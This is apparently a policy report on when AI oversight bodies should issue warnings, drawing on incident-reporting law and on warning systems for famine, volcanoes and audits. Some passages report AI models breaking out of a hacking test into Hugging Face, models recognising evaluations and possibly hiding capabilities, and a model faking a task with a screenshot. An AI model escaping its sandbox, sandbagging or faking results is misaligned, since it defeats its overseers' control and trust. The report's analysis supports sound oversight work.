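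In this desk exercise, the team chose the ten cases and applied its own criteria to them, and it accepts that other assessors might have sorted them differently. The cases were also not entirely separate, since both Russian ones draw on the same entry in a public database of AI incidents. More importantly for a warning body, every case was already a known incident or allegation, so the exercise can show how a rule might miss a danger but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

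### What the EU and California count as an incident

Both laws cover when companies must report to the authorities, but not when an outside body should issue a warning. They still matter to warning bodies, which may never learn of an incident that no company has to report.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The European Commission (2025) lists them in draft guidance:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
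- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident counts even if the AI system led to the harm only indirectly. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report an incident, or up to ten after a death and two after a disruption of infrastructure. Those providers have time to prepare, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

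Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code on how to comply, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was involved. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. However, the chapter also says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so a company could argue that a theft with no known consequences isn't yet a serious incident. Signatories provide data on near misses only as background in a report about an incident that did cause harm.

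The State of California requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

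A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that provides expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

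The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do not apply to every category. One injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage after a theft would also count, but that wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The company's duty to report is narrower.

Under both sets of rules, some events that should concern a warning body go unreported, or are reported to the authorities only because a company has signed a voluntary code.

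| Event | California's SB 53 | EU rules for advanced general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known injury | No report | Report within five days under the voluntary code |
| A model escapes control and injures nobody | Report only if it meets the test for deception | Report if it leads to a serious breach or one of the four harms |
| A company narrowly avoids an incident | No report | No separate report |
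| A chatbot seriously damages one user's mental health | Normally no report | Report within 15 days under the voluntary code |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report its models' breach of Hugging Face under SB 53, or under laws in New York and Illinois that use the same definition. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply. The models had got around their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. They were taking a hacking test at the time, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Because the damage was limited, the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have needed a thorough investigation to settle these points, and Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to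 start one.

The answer may be different in Europe. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the breach.

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. That could be an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in a field such as biology, or a security failure. This would produce many more reports, most of them minor, which they think is acceptable as long as each report is short. California already requires one kind of report even when no harm has occurred. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months.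 But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the state keeps them confidential.

### Famine and the cost of certainty

Famine classification avoids most of this vagueness. Aid agencies and governments share a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, and use the word "famine" only for phase 5. An area reaches phase 5 when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a district of 500,000 people, the last condition means 100 deaths a day. The definition is precise enough to withstand political argument, but many people must already be dying before anyone can apply it.

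The 2011 famine in Somalia showed the harm this can do. In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network warned that the La Niña weather pattern would probably bring poor rains. The autumn rains failed. In March 2011 the network warned that parts of the south could face famine if the spring rains failed too, and they did. By early June it was describing the eastern Horn of Africa as the world's most severe food emergency. The UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia on July 20, 2011, eleven months after the first warning, and added more areas in August and September.

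In a study for the UN's food agency and the early warning network, Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. Roughly half of the deaths, about 130,000, came before the declaration.

Donors had responded weakly to the earlier warnings. Once the UN used the word "famine", funding rose sharply within weeks, and in early August the United States eased counterterrorism rules that had discouraged aid groups from working in areas held by the militant group al-Shabaab. An earlier declaration would not necessarily have saved everyone who died before July. The World Food Programme had suspended its work in much of the south in January 2010 because of threats and demands from armed groups, and more money alone would not have brought it back. Press coverage was growing in the same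 weeks, so the rise in funding can't be attributed entirely to the declaration.

The method of measurement adds to the delay. According to *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026), classifications typically come out every three to six months for each country and require teams in the field. Anyone who can keep those teams out can also delay a declaration. Pedersen proposes an automated system that would issue weekly forecasts. One ground for its top alert would be at least a 50% chance of phase 4 or worse within 90 days. In principle, the warning would then come before the deaths. The evidence for the system is thin so far, and Pedersen's company sells subscriptions to it. It gives Somalia a 74% chance for July 2011, but famine was declared that same month, and Pedersen set the system's parameters knowing what had happened.

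An AI body could make the same mistake with a term such as "loss of control". If it reserved the term for cases with confirmed injuries, governments might learn to wait for it and treat every milder warning as a sign that the situation was not yet serious. Attaching some action to the lower levels would help, because officials could then respond to phase 3 or 4 instead of waiting for phase 5.

### Capability tests as triggers

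AI companies have already set thresholds for alarm. Under their safety frameworks, a company will add certain protections if a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. A warning body could use the same thresholds. Since the company has said in advance what would alarm it, the body would only have to find out whether it had happened.

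Many of the risk levels that companies set are too vague to trigger a warning. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often defined their levels with words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

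Levels also differ between companies, so one model could cross its maker's level while an equally dangerous model from another company does not. A warning body that adopted each company's level would warn more often about the more cautious companies. Mengesha and colleagues also write that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a level.

Some frameworks include an earlier signal, like the lower phases of the famine scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The EU's voluntary code calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. An oversight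 body could treat that estimate itself as a trigger. If a company expected to pass the next level in six months, the body could ask now whether anyone was ready.

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, a behaviour included in the EU code's definition of deception. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. As models get better at recognising tests, people should rely less on the absence of a warning after a low score.

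High scores can also mislead. Arnold and Llerena describe a case in which METR asked a model to update a web app, and the model instead took a screenshot of a fake version. A careless grader would have credited the model with a skill it had not shown.

Even an accurate score describes only what a model can do under test conditions. The danger it poses in use also depends on who can access it, what safeguards it has and what its users already know. For the red line on biological weapons, the Chinese framework prescribes sets of biology questions, among other tests. A model might answer them well and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. A Chinese government-affiliated institute came closer to assessing real use when it tested fifteen code-writing models and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models.

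A warning body that relies on capability scores can also miss a danger. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, when the models broke into Hugging Face. From a high score, a warning body would have learned that the models were good at hacking, but not that the test environment had an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet.

### Fixed rules and discretion

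With a fixed rule, companies know what they must report. A body that warns because a number has passed its limit is harder to accuse of bias, and officials are less able to talk it out of a warning. But a fixed rule also gives people a reason to stay just within its limit. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident", so a company has an interest in describing one long campaign as many small incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company benefits from assessing less.

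Numerical limits also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned in a statement published with it that hundreds of models might pass the Act's limit of 10^25 operations within a few years, although the law was aimed at a handful. Some rules also leave out the dangers that are hardest to measure. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks that officials consider less likely than one in 100,000 or more than two years away. Estimating such a probability for a new kind of AI failure is close to guesswork.

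Discretion makes it easier to respond to surprises, but it also lets anyone who dislikes warnings press the body not to issue one. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary language in most of the companies' frameworks, which used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow all of them to relax their standards together. A public body faces different pressures, but an official who is free to decide whether a test result matters could still be pressed, perhaps by a minister, to dismiss it.

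The two approaches combine fairly well if rules determine only when the body must consider a warning. A stolen model, an escape from a test environment or a jump in a standing condition would oblige the body to consider a warning and record its reasons if it chose not to give one. Its experts would still decide whether to warn, and they could also open cases that no rule had foreseen. The rules could be quite loose, since an unnecessary trigger would take some staff time but would not frighten anyone. NASA's aviation reporting system has used loose triggers for decades. Any pilot's report can lead it to consider an alert, but very few reports result in one.

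## How to weigh false alarms against missed dangers

Once a trigger goes off, the body has to decide how likely the harm must be before it warns. Weather forecasters have studied this problem since at least the 1920s, and their basic answer is a one-line calculation.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C*, that acting prevents a loss *L*, and that the harm will happen with probability *p* if nobody acts. Doing nothing then costs *pL* on average, while acting costs *C* whether or not the danger was real. Acting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the body should warn when

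*p* > *C*/*L*

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Running to the flock costs $60 if six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and ignoring a real wolf costs $600 if it takes three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his shouts might then be false alarms, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

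The threshold for acting is much lower for severe dangers. Suppose the loss is 100 times the cost of acting, *C*, which puts the threshold at 1%, and a body issues one warning a month, each about a danger with a 2% probability. Acting on all 24 warnings over two years costs 24*C* and prevents an average loss of 48*C*, so it is worthwhile. But if the dangers are unrelated, there is a 62% chance that all 24 warnings are false alarms, even though each was the right decision on the evidence.

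When a warning that gave a low probability of danger turns out to be a false alarm, that is almost no evidence that the probability was wrong. The villagers in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story from an online forum, overlook this when they find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong. Checking whether dangers rated at 2% really occur about 2% of the time would take hundreds of such warnings, and few oversight bodies will ever issue that many.

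*L* is only the loss that acting would prevent. If the addressee could at most halve the danger, *L* halves and the threshold doubles. A body therefore needs some idea of both how bad the harm would be and what the addressee can do about it.

### Why an accurate test still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous AI models and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones. Most people would call that accurate, but the chance that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous. Call the base rate *s*, the share of dangerous models that the test flags *H*, and the share of harmless models that it flags *F*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model is dangerous:

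*sH* / (*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

Here are the results for 10,000 models.

| Base rate | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 500 | 1.9% |

The test is equally good in every row, but harmless models become so numerous that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the dangerous ones.

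The US government faced this problem when it used lie detectors to look for spies among its staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the numbers of false alarms and missed spies depend on the test's accuracy, its threshold and the proportion of spies among those tested. The National Academies, which published the report, said that if no more than one employee in 1,000 is a serious security risk, the test would flag at least hundreds of innocent people for each spy it caught, even on optimistic assumptions. The test result alone could not distinguish the spies from the innocent.

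A flag that is probably wrong may still justify a warning. If a flagged model has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, acting is worthwhile when the loss is more than about 54 times the cost of acting. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the general condition for a warning system to do better than never acting: *H*/*F* > [*C*/(*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*], where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate, *C* the cost of acting, *L* the loss and *s* the base rate. In the example, *H*/*F* is 19, because the test is 19 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a harmless one. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that is enough if the loss is 100 times the cost, which requires a ratio of about 10, but not if the loss is only ten times the cost, which requires 111.

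Staying silent after a clean result can be just as hard to justify. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a body thinks a model is equally likely to give such answers at a worrying rate or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, cuts the probability that the model has that rate from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability falls only to about 43%, so the body has learned very little.

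More prompts help, but Kaur shows that a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps faster. If a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. Attackers who succeed against nearly every model, safe or dangerous, provide almost no information.

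### When people stop listening

So far we have assumed that the addressee acts on every warning. If the addressee acts on only a share *k* of warnings, the average cost of a warning becomes *kC* + (1 − *k*)*pL*, which is still less than *pL* exactly when *p* is above *C*/*L*. Inattention therefore makes every warning less useful, but it is no reason to issue fewer warnings.

The threshold should change if false alarms make people less attentive. Suppose five of 100 suspicious episodes are real dangers, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 40. With a low threshold, a body warns 50 times and catches all five dangers, while with a high threshold it warns six times and catches three.

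| | Low threshold | High threshold | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Total cost if everyone complies | 50 | 86 | 200 |
| Compliance after that many false alarms | 30% | 90% | n/a |
| Total cost at that compliance | 155 | 97.4 | 200 |

If everyone complies, the low threshold is better, because its 44 extra warnings cost 44 and prevent two losses that total 80. If compliance falls to 30%, people spend only 15 on precautions, but on average they suffer 3.5 of the five losses, which cost 140 and bring the total to 155. The high threshold with 90% compliance costs 97.4: 5.4 for precautions, 12 for ignored warnings, and 80 for the two dangers that the body missed.

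The ranking reverses because the benefit of a set of warnings depends on how many people comply. With full compliance, the low threshold would save 150 compared with silence, and the high one 114. At 30% compliance, the low threshold saves only 45, which is still better than silence but less than the 102.6 that the high threshold saves at 90%. Compliance has to fall steeply for the ranking to reverse. If the high threshold gets 90% compliance, the low one remains better as long as more than about 68% of people comply with it, so a body that raised its threshold because compliance had slipped to 75% would do more harm than good.

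These compliance figures are invented, and findings from field studies conflict on whether, and by how much, false alarms reduce compliance. Roulston and Smith also had to assume how the two are related. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common and compliance equals the warning threshold, so a body that warned at 30% would get 30% compliance. The best threshold is then about 58% when precautions are very cheap. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the simple rule.

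They then tried more realistic patterns in which confident forecasts are rarer. With *C*/*L* at 1%, raising the threshold helped most when confident forecasts were still fairly common and people only mildly disliked false alarms. In that case, raising it from 1% to about 30% cut average costs by more than half. But where confident forecasts were rare and people strongly disliked false alarms, even the best threshold cut costs by less than 5%, because those people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never come. AI bodies are probably closer to the second case. If so, raising the threshold will do little for them, and they would gain more from whatever keeps people listening.

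*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates 1,000 years of floods in a town whose readiness depends half on its memory of past floods and half on its trust in the warning system. Trust rises after a correct warning, falls after a miss or a false alarm, and stays the same when there is no warning and no flood. In one run, a string of false alarms around the 430s drained the town's trust. When a flood came in year 452, it did more damage than in an older version of the model that left out trust, even though the forecasters had correctly warned of it.

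Even when precautions were free, the forecasters in this model did best with a fairly high threshold for warning, because each false alarm raised the damage from later floods, an effect Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost". It mattered most in towns with high levees, where floods were so rare that memories faded and forecasters had few chances to earn trust. An AI body that watches for catastrophes is in much the same position. But the best threshold dropped under the assumption that people punish a miss much more than a false alarm, so a body that raises its threshold to protect its reputation needs to know which mistake its audience minds more.

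### Where the rule strains for AI

The rule needs a probability, but AI experts' estimates differ by factors of more than 100. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who were worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. Estimates also depended heavily on assumptions about progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly.

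People who disagree widely about the probability of a danger can still agree on some precautions. Suppose a worried camp puts the probability at 20%, sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the danger would cause $100 billion in losses. By the cost-loss rule, the worried camp would spend up to $20 billion to prevent it and the sceptics up to $120 million. Both should accept any effective precaution that costs less than $120 million. They need to settle the probability only for more expensive ones.

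Companies' own thresholds offer little help with the estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they usually describe a level of capability instead of the likelihood and severity of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. Analysts would write representative scenarios, estimate the harm that would occur without AI and the extra harm that AI makes possible, and adjust both estimates using test scores. The results would still be rough, but critics could see which assumption they disagreed with.

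A second difficulty is that the party that bears *C* is often not the one that would suffer *L*. With the earlier figures of 1 and 40, the threshold is 2.5%. If a company would pay the whole cost of a delay but bear only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 25%, so it could fully believe a warning about a 10% danger and still have a financial reason to ignore it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the same imbalance, in which the costs of precaution fall on a few developers while the benefits are spread widely. Compliance could therefore be low even if the body had never raised a false alarm.

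The body that warns also has its own interests. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) compared the warnings that would suit a member of the public with those that would suit a forecaster worried about embarrassment. It used invented losses for both and applied them to rainfall forecasts for the English county of Devon. The public would have wanted red warnings, the highest level, for the most extreme forecasts, but the forecaster would never have issued one. A Met Office tool suggested warnings closer to the forecaster's, with one red warning all winter.

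Weather services can correct a bad warning threshold after a few seasons. Mengesha argues that AI governance may not be able to learn this way, because the potential harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking. An oversight body could check its judgement against smaller, more frequent incidents, but a good record on data leaks might be weak evidence that it would judge a catastrophic risk well.

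### Precaution and unlimited losses

The cost-loss rule minimises average cost, which may be the wrong aim for some dangers. A town can recover its losses from a mild flood over the following dry years, but after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no later years in which to recover. The precautionary approach is therefore to warn at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, accepting more false alarms to avoid the worst outcome.

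Stephenson's work puts this reply in mathematical form. In an example with 30 daily forecasts, the dangerous event happens on one day in 30 on average, and *C*/*L* is 10%. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should warn on about 8% of harmless days and would catch just under half of the events. To minimise the loss exceeded only in the worst 1% of months, the forecaster should warn on about 23% of harmless days and would catch about three quarters of the events. The gap widens as events become rarer. If losses have an upper limit and forecasting skill fades for the rarest events, a forecaster who considers only the average loss will hardly ever warn about them.

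But precaution needs a limit, because if *L* is infinite, *C*/*L* is zero, and a danger with any nonzero probability justifies a warning, however expensive it is to obey. An infinite *L* also makes it impossible to set priorities, since a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-ten danger both have an infinite expected loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a related problem, "hyperanxiety", in which a regulator or insurer greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and so delays a useful technology.

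In Roulston and Smith's version of the compliance model, a body with a threshold of zero warns all the time and nobody listens, so it fails to prevent the catastrophe the threshold was meant to avoid. That follows from their assumption about compliance, but it is hard to imagine an audience that would obey a permanent alarm. A large *L* justifies a low threshold, provided the body states a finite figure for it and counts the attention each warning uses up.

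### Graded warnings

Much of the difficulty comes from having only one kind of warning. If every warning calls for a burdensome response, the body must either ask for that response when the probability of danger is small or keep quiet. With several levels of warning, it can ask for a small step early on and a larger one if the evidence gets stronger.

Economou and colleagues assign each level its own cost of protection. The table below simplifies their figures for the public by assuming the weather will be either harmless or severe. The last column shows when each level has the lowest average cost.

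| Level | Cost of precautions | Remaining damage if severe | Cheapest when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (no warning) | 0 | 100 | below 8% |
| Yellow | 4 | 48 | 8% to 31% |
| Amber | 12 | 22 | 31% to 59% |
| Red | 25 | 0 | above 59% |

If red were the only warning available, the forecaster should issue it when the probability of danger reaches 25%. People would then get no warning at 10% and would have to pay for full protection at 40%. With all the warning levels available, they start taking cheap precautions at 8% and pay for full protection only above 59%.

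Grading would also have helped in the example of the 100 episodes. Suppose the body issues red warnings for the six most worrying episodes and yellow warnings for the next 44, which include the two real dangers that the high threshold missed. Responding to a yellow warning costs 0.2 and prevents half the loss. If 90% of people obey red warnings and 30% obey yellow ones, the total cost is about 88, compared with 97.4 for the high threshold alone. The gain depends on people distinguishing the two levels. If yellow warnings wearied people so much that compliance with red fell below about 82%, the body would do better to drop the yellow warnings.

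At the lowest level, an AI body might ask a company to repeat a test with different methods. In the earlier example, if a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors also flagged the model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise from 1.9% to about 27%. In practice two tests often make some of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. At a middle level, the body might ask developers to restrict access while they investigate, and at the highest it might publicly recommend that they withdraw the model. The EU's scientific panel has only one formal level, the qualified alert, although its informal advice to the AI Office already serves as a lower one.

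Badly designed warning levels can raise alarms when there is no danger and miss serious risks. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, examine charts that set the warning level from a hazard's likelihood and severity. If the lowest likelihood band starts at zero and still earns a yellow warning, then the chart, read literally, requires a permanent yellow warning. Treating each band of severity separately can also hide risk. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in some band, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather triggers nothing, while one with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse triggers a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke avoid this by using the chance of moderate weather *or worse*, which is 27% in the first forecast. An AI body that rated each degree of harm separately could make the same mistake.

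They also want every band clearly defined, because otherwise two forecasters with the same estimate could issue different warnings. Australia's warning system gives each level a practical meaning by matching it to what people should do.

Roulston and Smith would publish only the probability, so that each user could apply their own *C*/*L*. Earlier research reviewed in Bolton and Katok's *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (2018) found that people make better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, though still not the best possible ones. Publishing only the probability works well for a farmer who owns both the crop and the frost covers, but less well for an AI company that would bear a tenth of the loss. The company could read the probability correctly and still carry on because it was below the company's own threshold of 25%. A body that warns such a company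 should publish both the probability and the action it thinks the danger justifies when everyone's losses are counted.

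## What false alarms and silence have cost

The costs in the worked examples above were mostly invented, because few fields record the harm from both false alarms and silence. Two volcanic crises are close to a matched pair. In 1976 French officials on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated about 73,000 people from around La Soufrière, and the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985 Colombian officials did not evacuate the town of Armero, below Nevado del Ruiz, and a mudflow killed most of its people.

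### Two volcanoes

La Soufrière normally produced about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. In March 1976 it produced 607, and on July 8 it exploded. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order, and nearly all were home two weeks later. Scientists then argued in public about whether fresh magma was rising. Explosions of steam and old rock are dangerous mainly near the vent, but magma could cause a blast like the one that killed nearly 30,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902.

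*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs what followed. On August 10 the volcanologist John Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50%, which made the overall chance of a large eruption 12.5%. Within three days other scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, a sign of magma near the surface. On August 15 the prefect, who represented the French state on the island, ordered everyone out. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

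The glass turned out to be old material from an eruption in 1530. The volcano exploded 26 times and killed nobody. Hincks and colleagues report an estimated cost of $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or about $4,700 per evacuee, excluding livestock and uninsured belongings. Some of the damage lasted. The evacuation reinforced a plan to move banana exports away from the island's administrative capital, whose economy suffered badly, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). Many people still believe that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. *Main issues of an evacuation in case of volcanic crisis* (Chenet, Grancher and Redon, 2014) also found a bitter memory among residents, who thought the authorities had failed to plan and then decided in haste.

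Given the evidence available in 1976, though, the evacuation was probably right. Hincks and colleagues asked seven volcanologists how strongly each kind of observation available that year pointed to an eruption, and built a model from their answers. For August 31, it gave a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic one. If a magmatic eruption would have killed 10,000 people, then at 40% the evacuation would have saved 4,000 lives on average, at about $85,000 each. Even at Tomblin's 12.5%, the cost would have been about $274,000 a life. That is well below most values a government might put on a life, so the evacuation would still pass the cost-loss rule. The volcanologists knew the outcome, however, and admitted that they could not fully return to the thinking of 1976.

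It may not have been a false alarm, strictly speaking. The more widely accepted explanation is that the unrest was a "still-born" eruption, in which heat and gas from deep magma escaped through the volcano's water system before any magma broke out. But to the people who lost half a year of work, it looked as if nothing had happened.

The evacuees might have lost less if officials had been able to end the evacuation sooner. On September 15 an official scientific report still forecast major events within weeks or months. Four days later the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass. Even then, officials reopened areas piecemeal and ended the evacuation only in mid-December. When a warning is expensive to act on, the body issuing it should therefore say at the outset what evidence would lead it to withdraw the warning.

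Tomblin later joined the UN's disaster relief office, and in March 1985 he inspected Nevado del Ruiz, which had begun to shake and give off gas. He recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), describes the next eight months. INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, noted that earthquakes like these had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. Its October 7 map and a revised one in November showed mud covering all of Armero. The Colombian Congress complained that such efforts might scare the public, but the study team found no evidence that they had.

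| | La Soufrière, 1976 | Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large eruption, as experts put it beforehand | 12.5% (August 10) | About 25%, from similar earthquakes worldwide |
| People who left in advance | About 73,000, under orders | Some families, on their own initiative |
| Deaths | None | 20,000 to 24,000 at Armero, and up to 1,800 near Chinchiná |

The two percentages are rough and not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think the Colombians faced the smaller danger. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was "not willing to bear the economic or political costs" of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Voight calls the disaster a calculated risk. Officials ruled out an early evacuation, which left residents dependent on a warning in the last few hours.

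That warning failed for more ordinary reasons. Ash began to fall on Armero at about 5 p.m. on November 13, and the regional emergency committee advised towns to prepare for evacuation. By some accounts, radio announcements and a priest urged people to stay calm. The main eruption began just after nine. According to *The Warning Period*, another chapter of the Council's report, the regional civil defence director tried to radio Armero at about 9:45 to order people out but could not get through. The mud arrived after eleven. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. The mayor, who reportedly expected mud to move slowly, was saying over the radio that he saw little danger when it swept him away.

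A meeting to improve the evacuation plan was two days away. The radios failed and the mayor was confused for other reasons, but fear of a false alarm had already ruled out the one option that did not depend on either. As in Somalia in 2011, people with the power to act waited for certainty, and it came too late. An oversight body that prefers to wait for strong evidence should first make sure that a late warning can still get through.

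### The best-counted warning

Auditors issue thousands of warnings, so their record gives a much better idea of how often each error happens than two volcanoes can. When they check a company's accounts, they must also judge whether it can stay in business for about another year. If they seriously doubt it, they add a public warning, commonly called a going-concern opinion. Auditors are private firms paid by the companies they audit, but like a warning-only body, they cannot shut a company down.

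In *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues assembled 20,773 yearly records of listed American companies from 2000 to 2014. Their totals cover all four outcomes.

| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt within a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor warned** | 282 | 1,253 |
| **Auditor did not warn** | 240 | 18,998 |

About 82% of the warned companies did not go bankrupt within the year, and 46% of the bankruptcies came without a warning. Older American studies cited in *There's No Place Like Home* found that about 90% of warned companies avoided bankruptcy. The warnings were still informative, since a warned company was roughly 15 times as likely to go bankrupt as an unwarned one.

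A warning can be justified even if the company survives. The auditor warns of serious doubt, which can be reasonable when failure is much less likely than not, and some companies survive because they find new money or restructure in time. Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* makes the same point about the Netherlands, where the share of survivors looks even higher. More than 99% of warned organisations had not gone bankrupt 12 months after the date of the accounts, and 92% had not after 36 months. Some of the gap with the United States probably arises because the Dutch figures count from the date of the accounts. Dutch accounts often appear many months after the period they cover, so a company can fail before its auditor has issued a warning.

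Bosman identified 572 bankruptcies of organisations that needed an audit. Only 12% had filed their accounts on time in the year before they failed. Auditors had given a clean opinion shortly before the bankruptcy in just 39 cases, but this doesn't show that they rarely missed problems, because most of the organisations had no opinion on file. Bosman suggests that outsiders should treat late or missing accounts as a warning sign in their own right.

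The pandemic led Dutch auditors to issue far more warnings, 1,759 in 2020 compared with 504 in 2019, while the bankruptcies in Bosman's sample fell from 70 to 35. State aid probably rescued many of the warned organisations, so the warnings were better than the statistics suggest.

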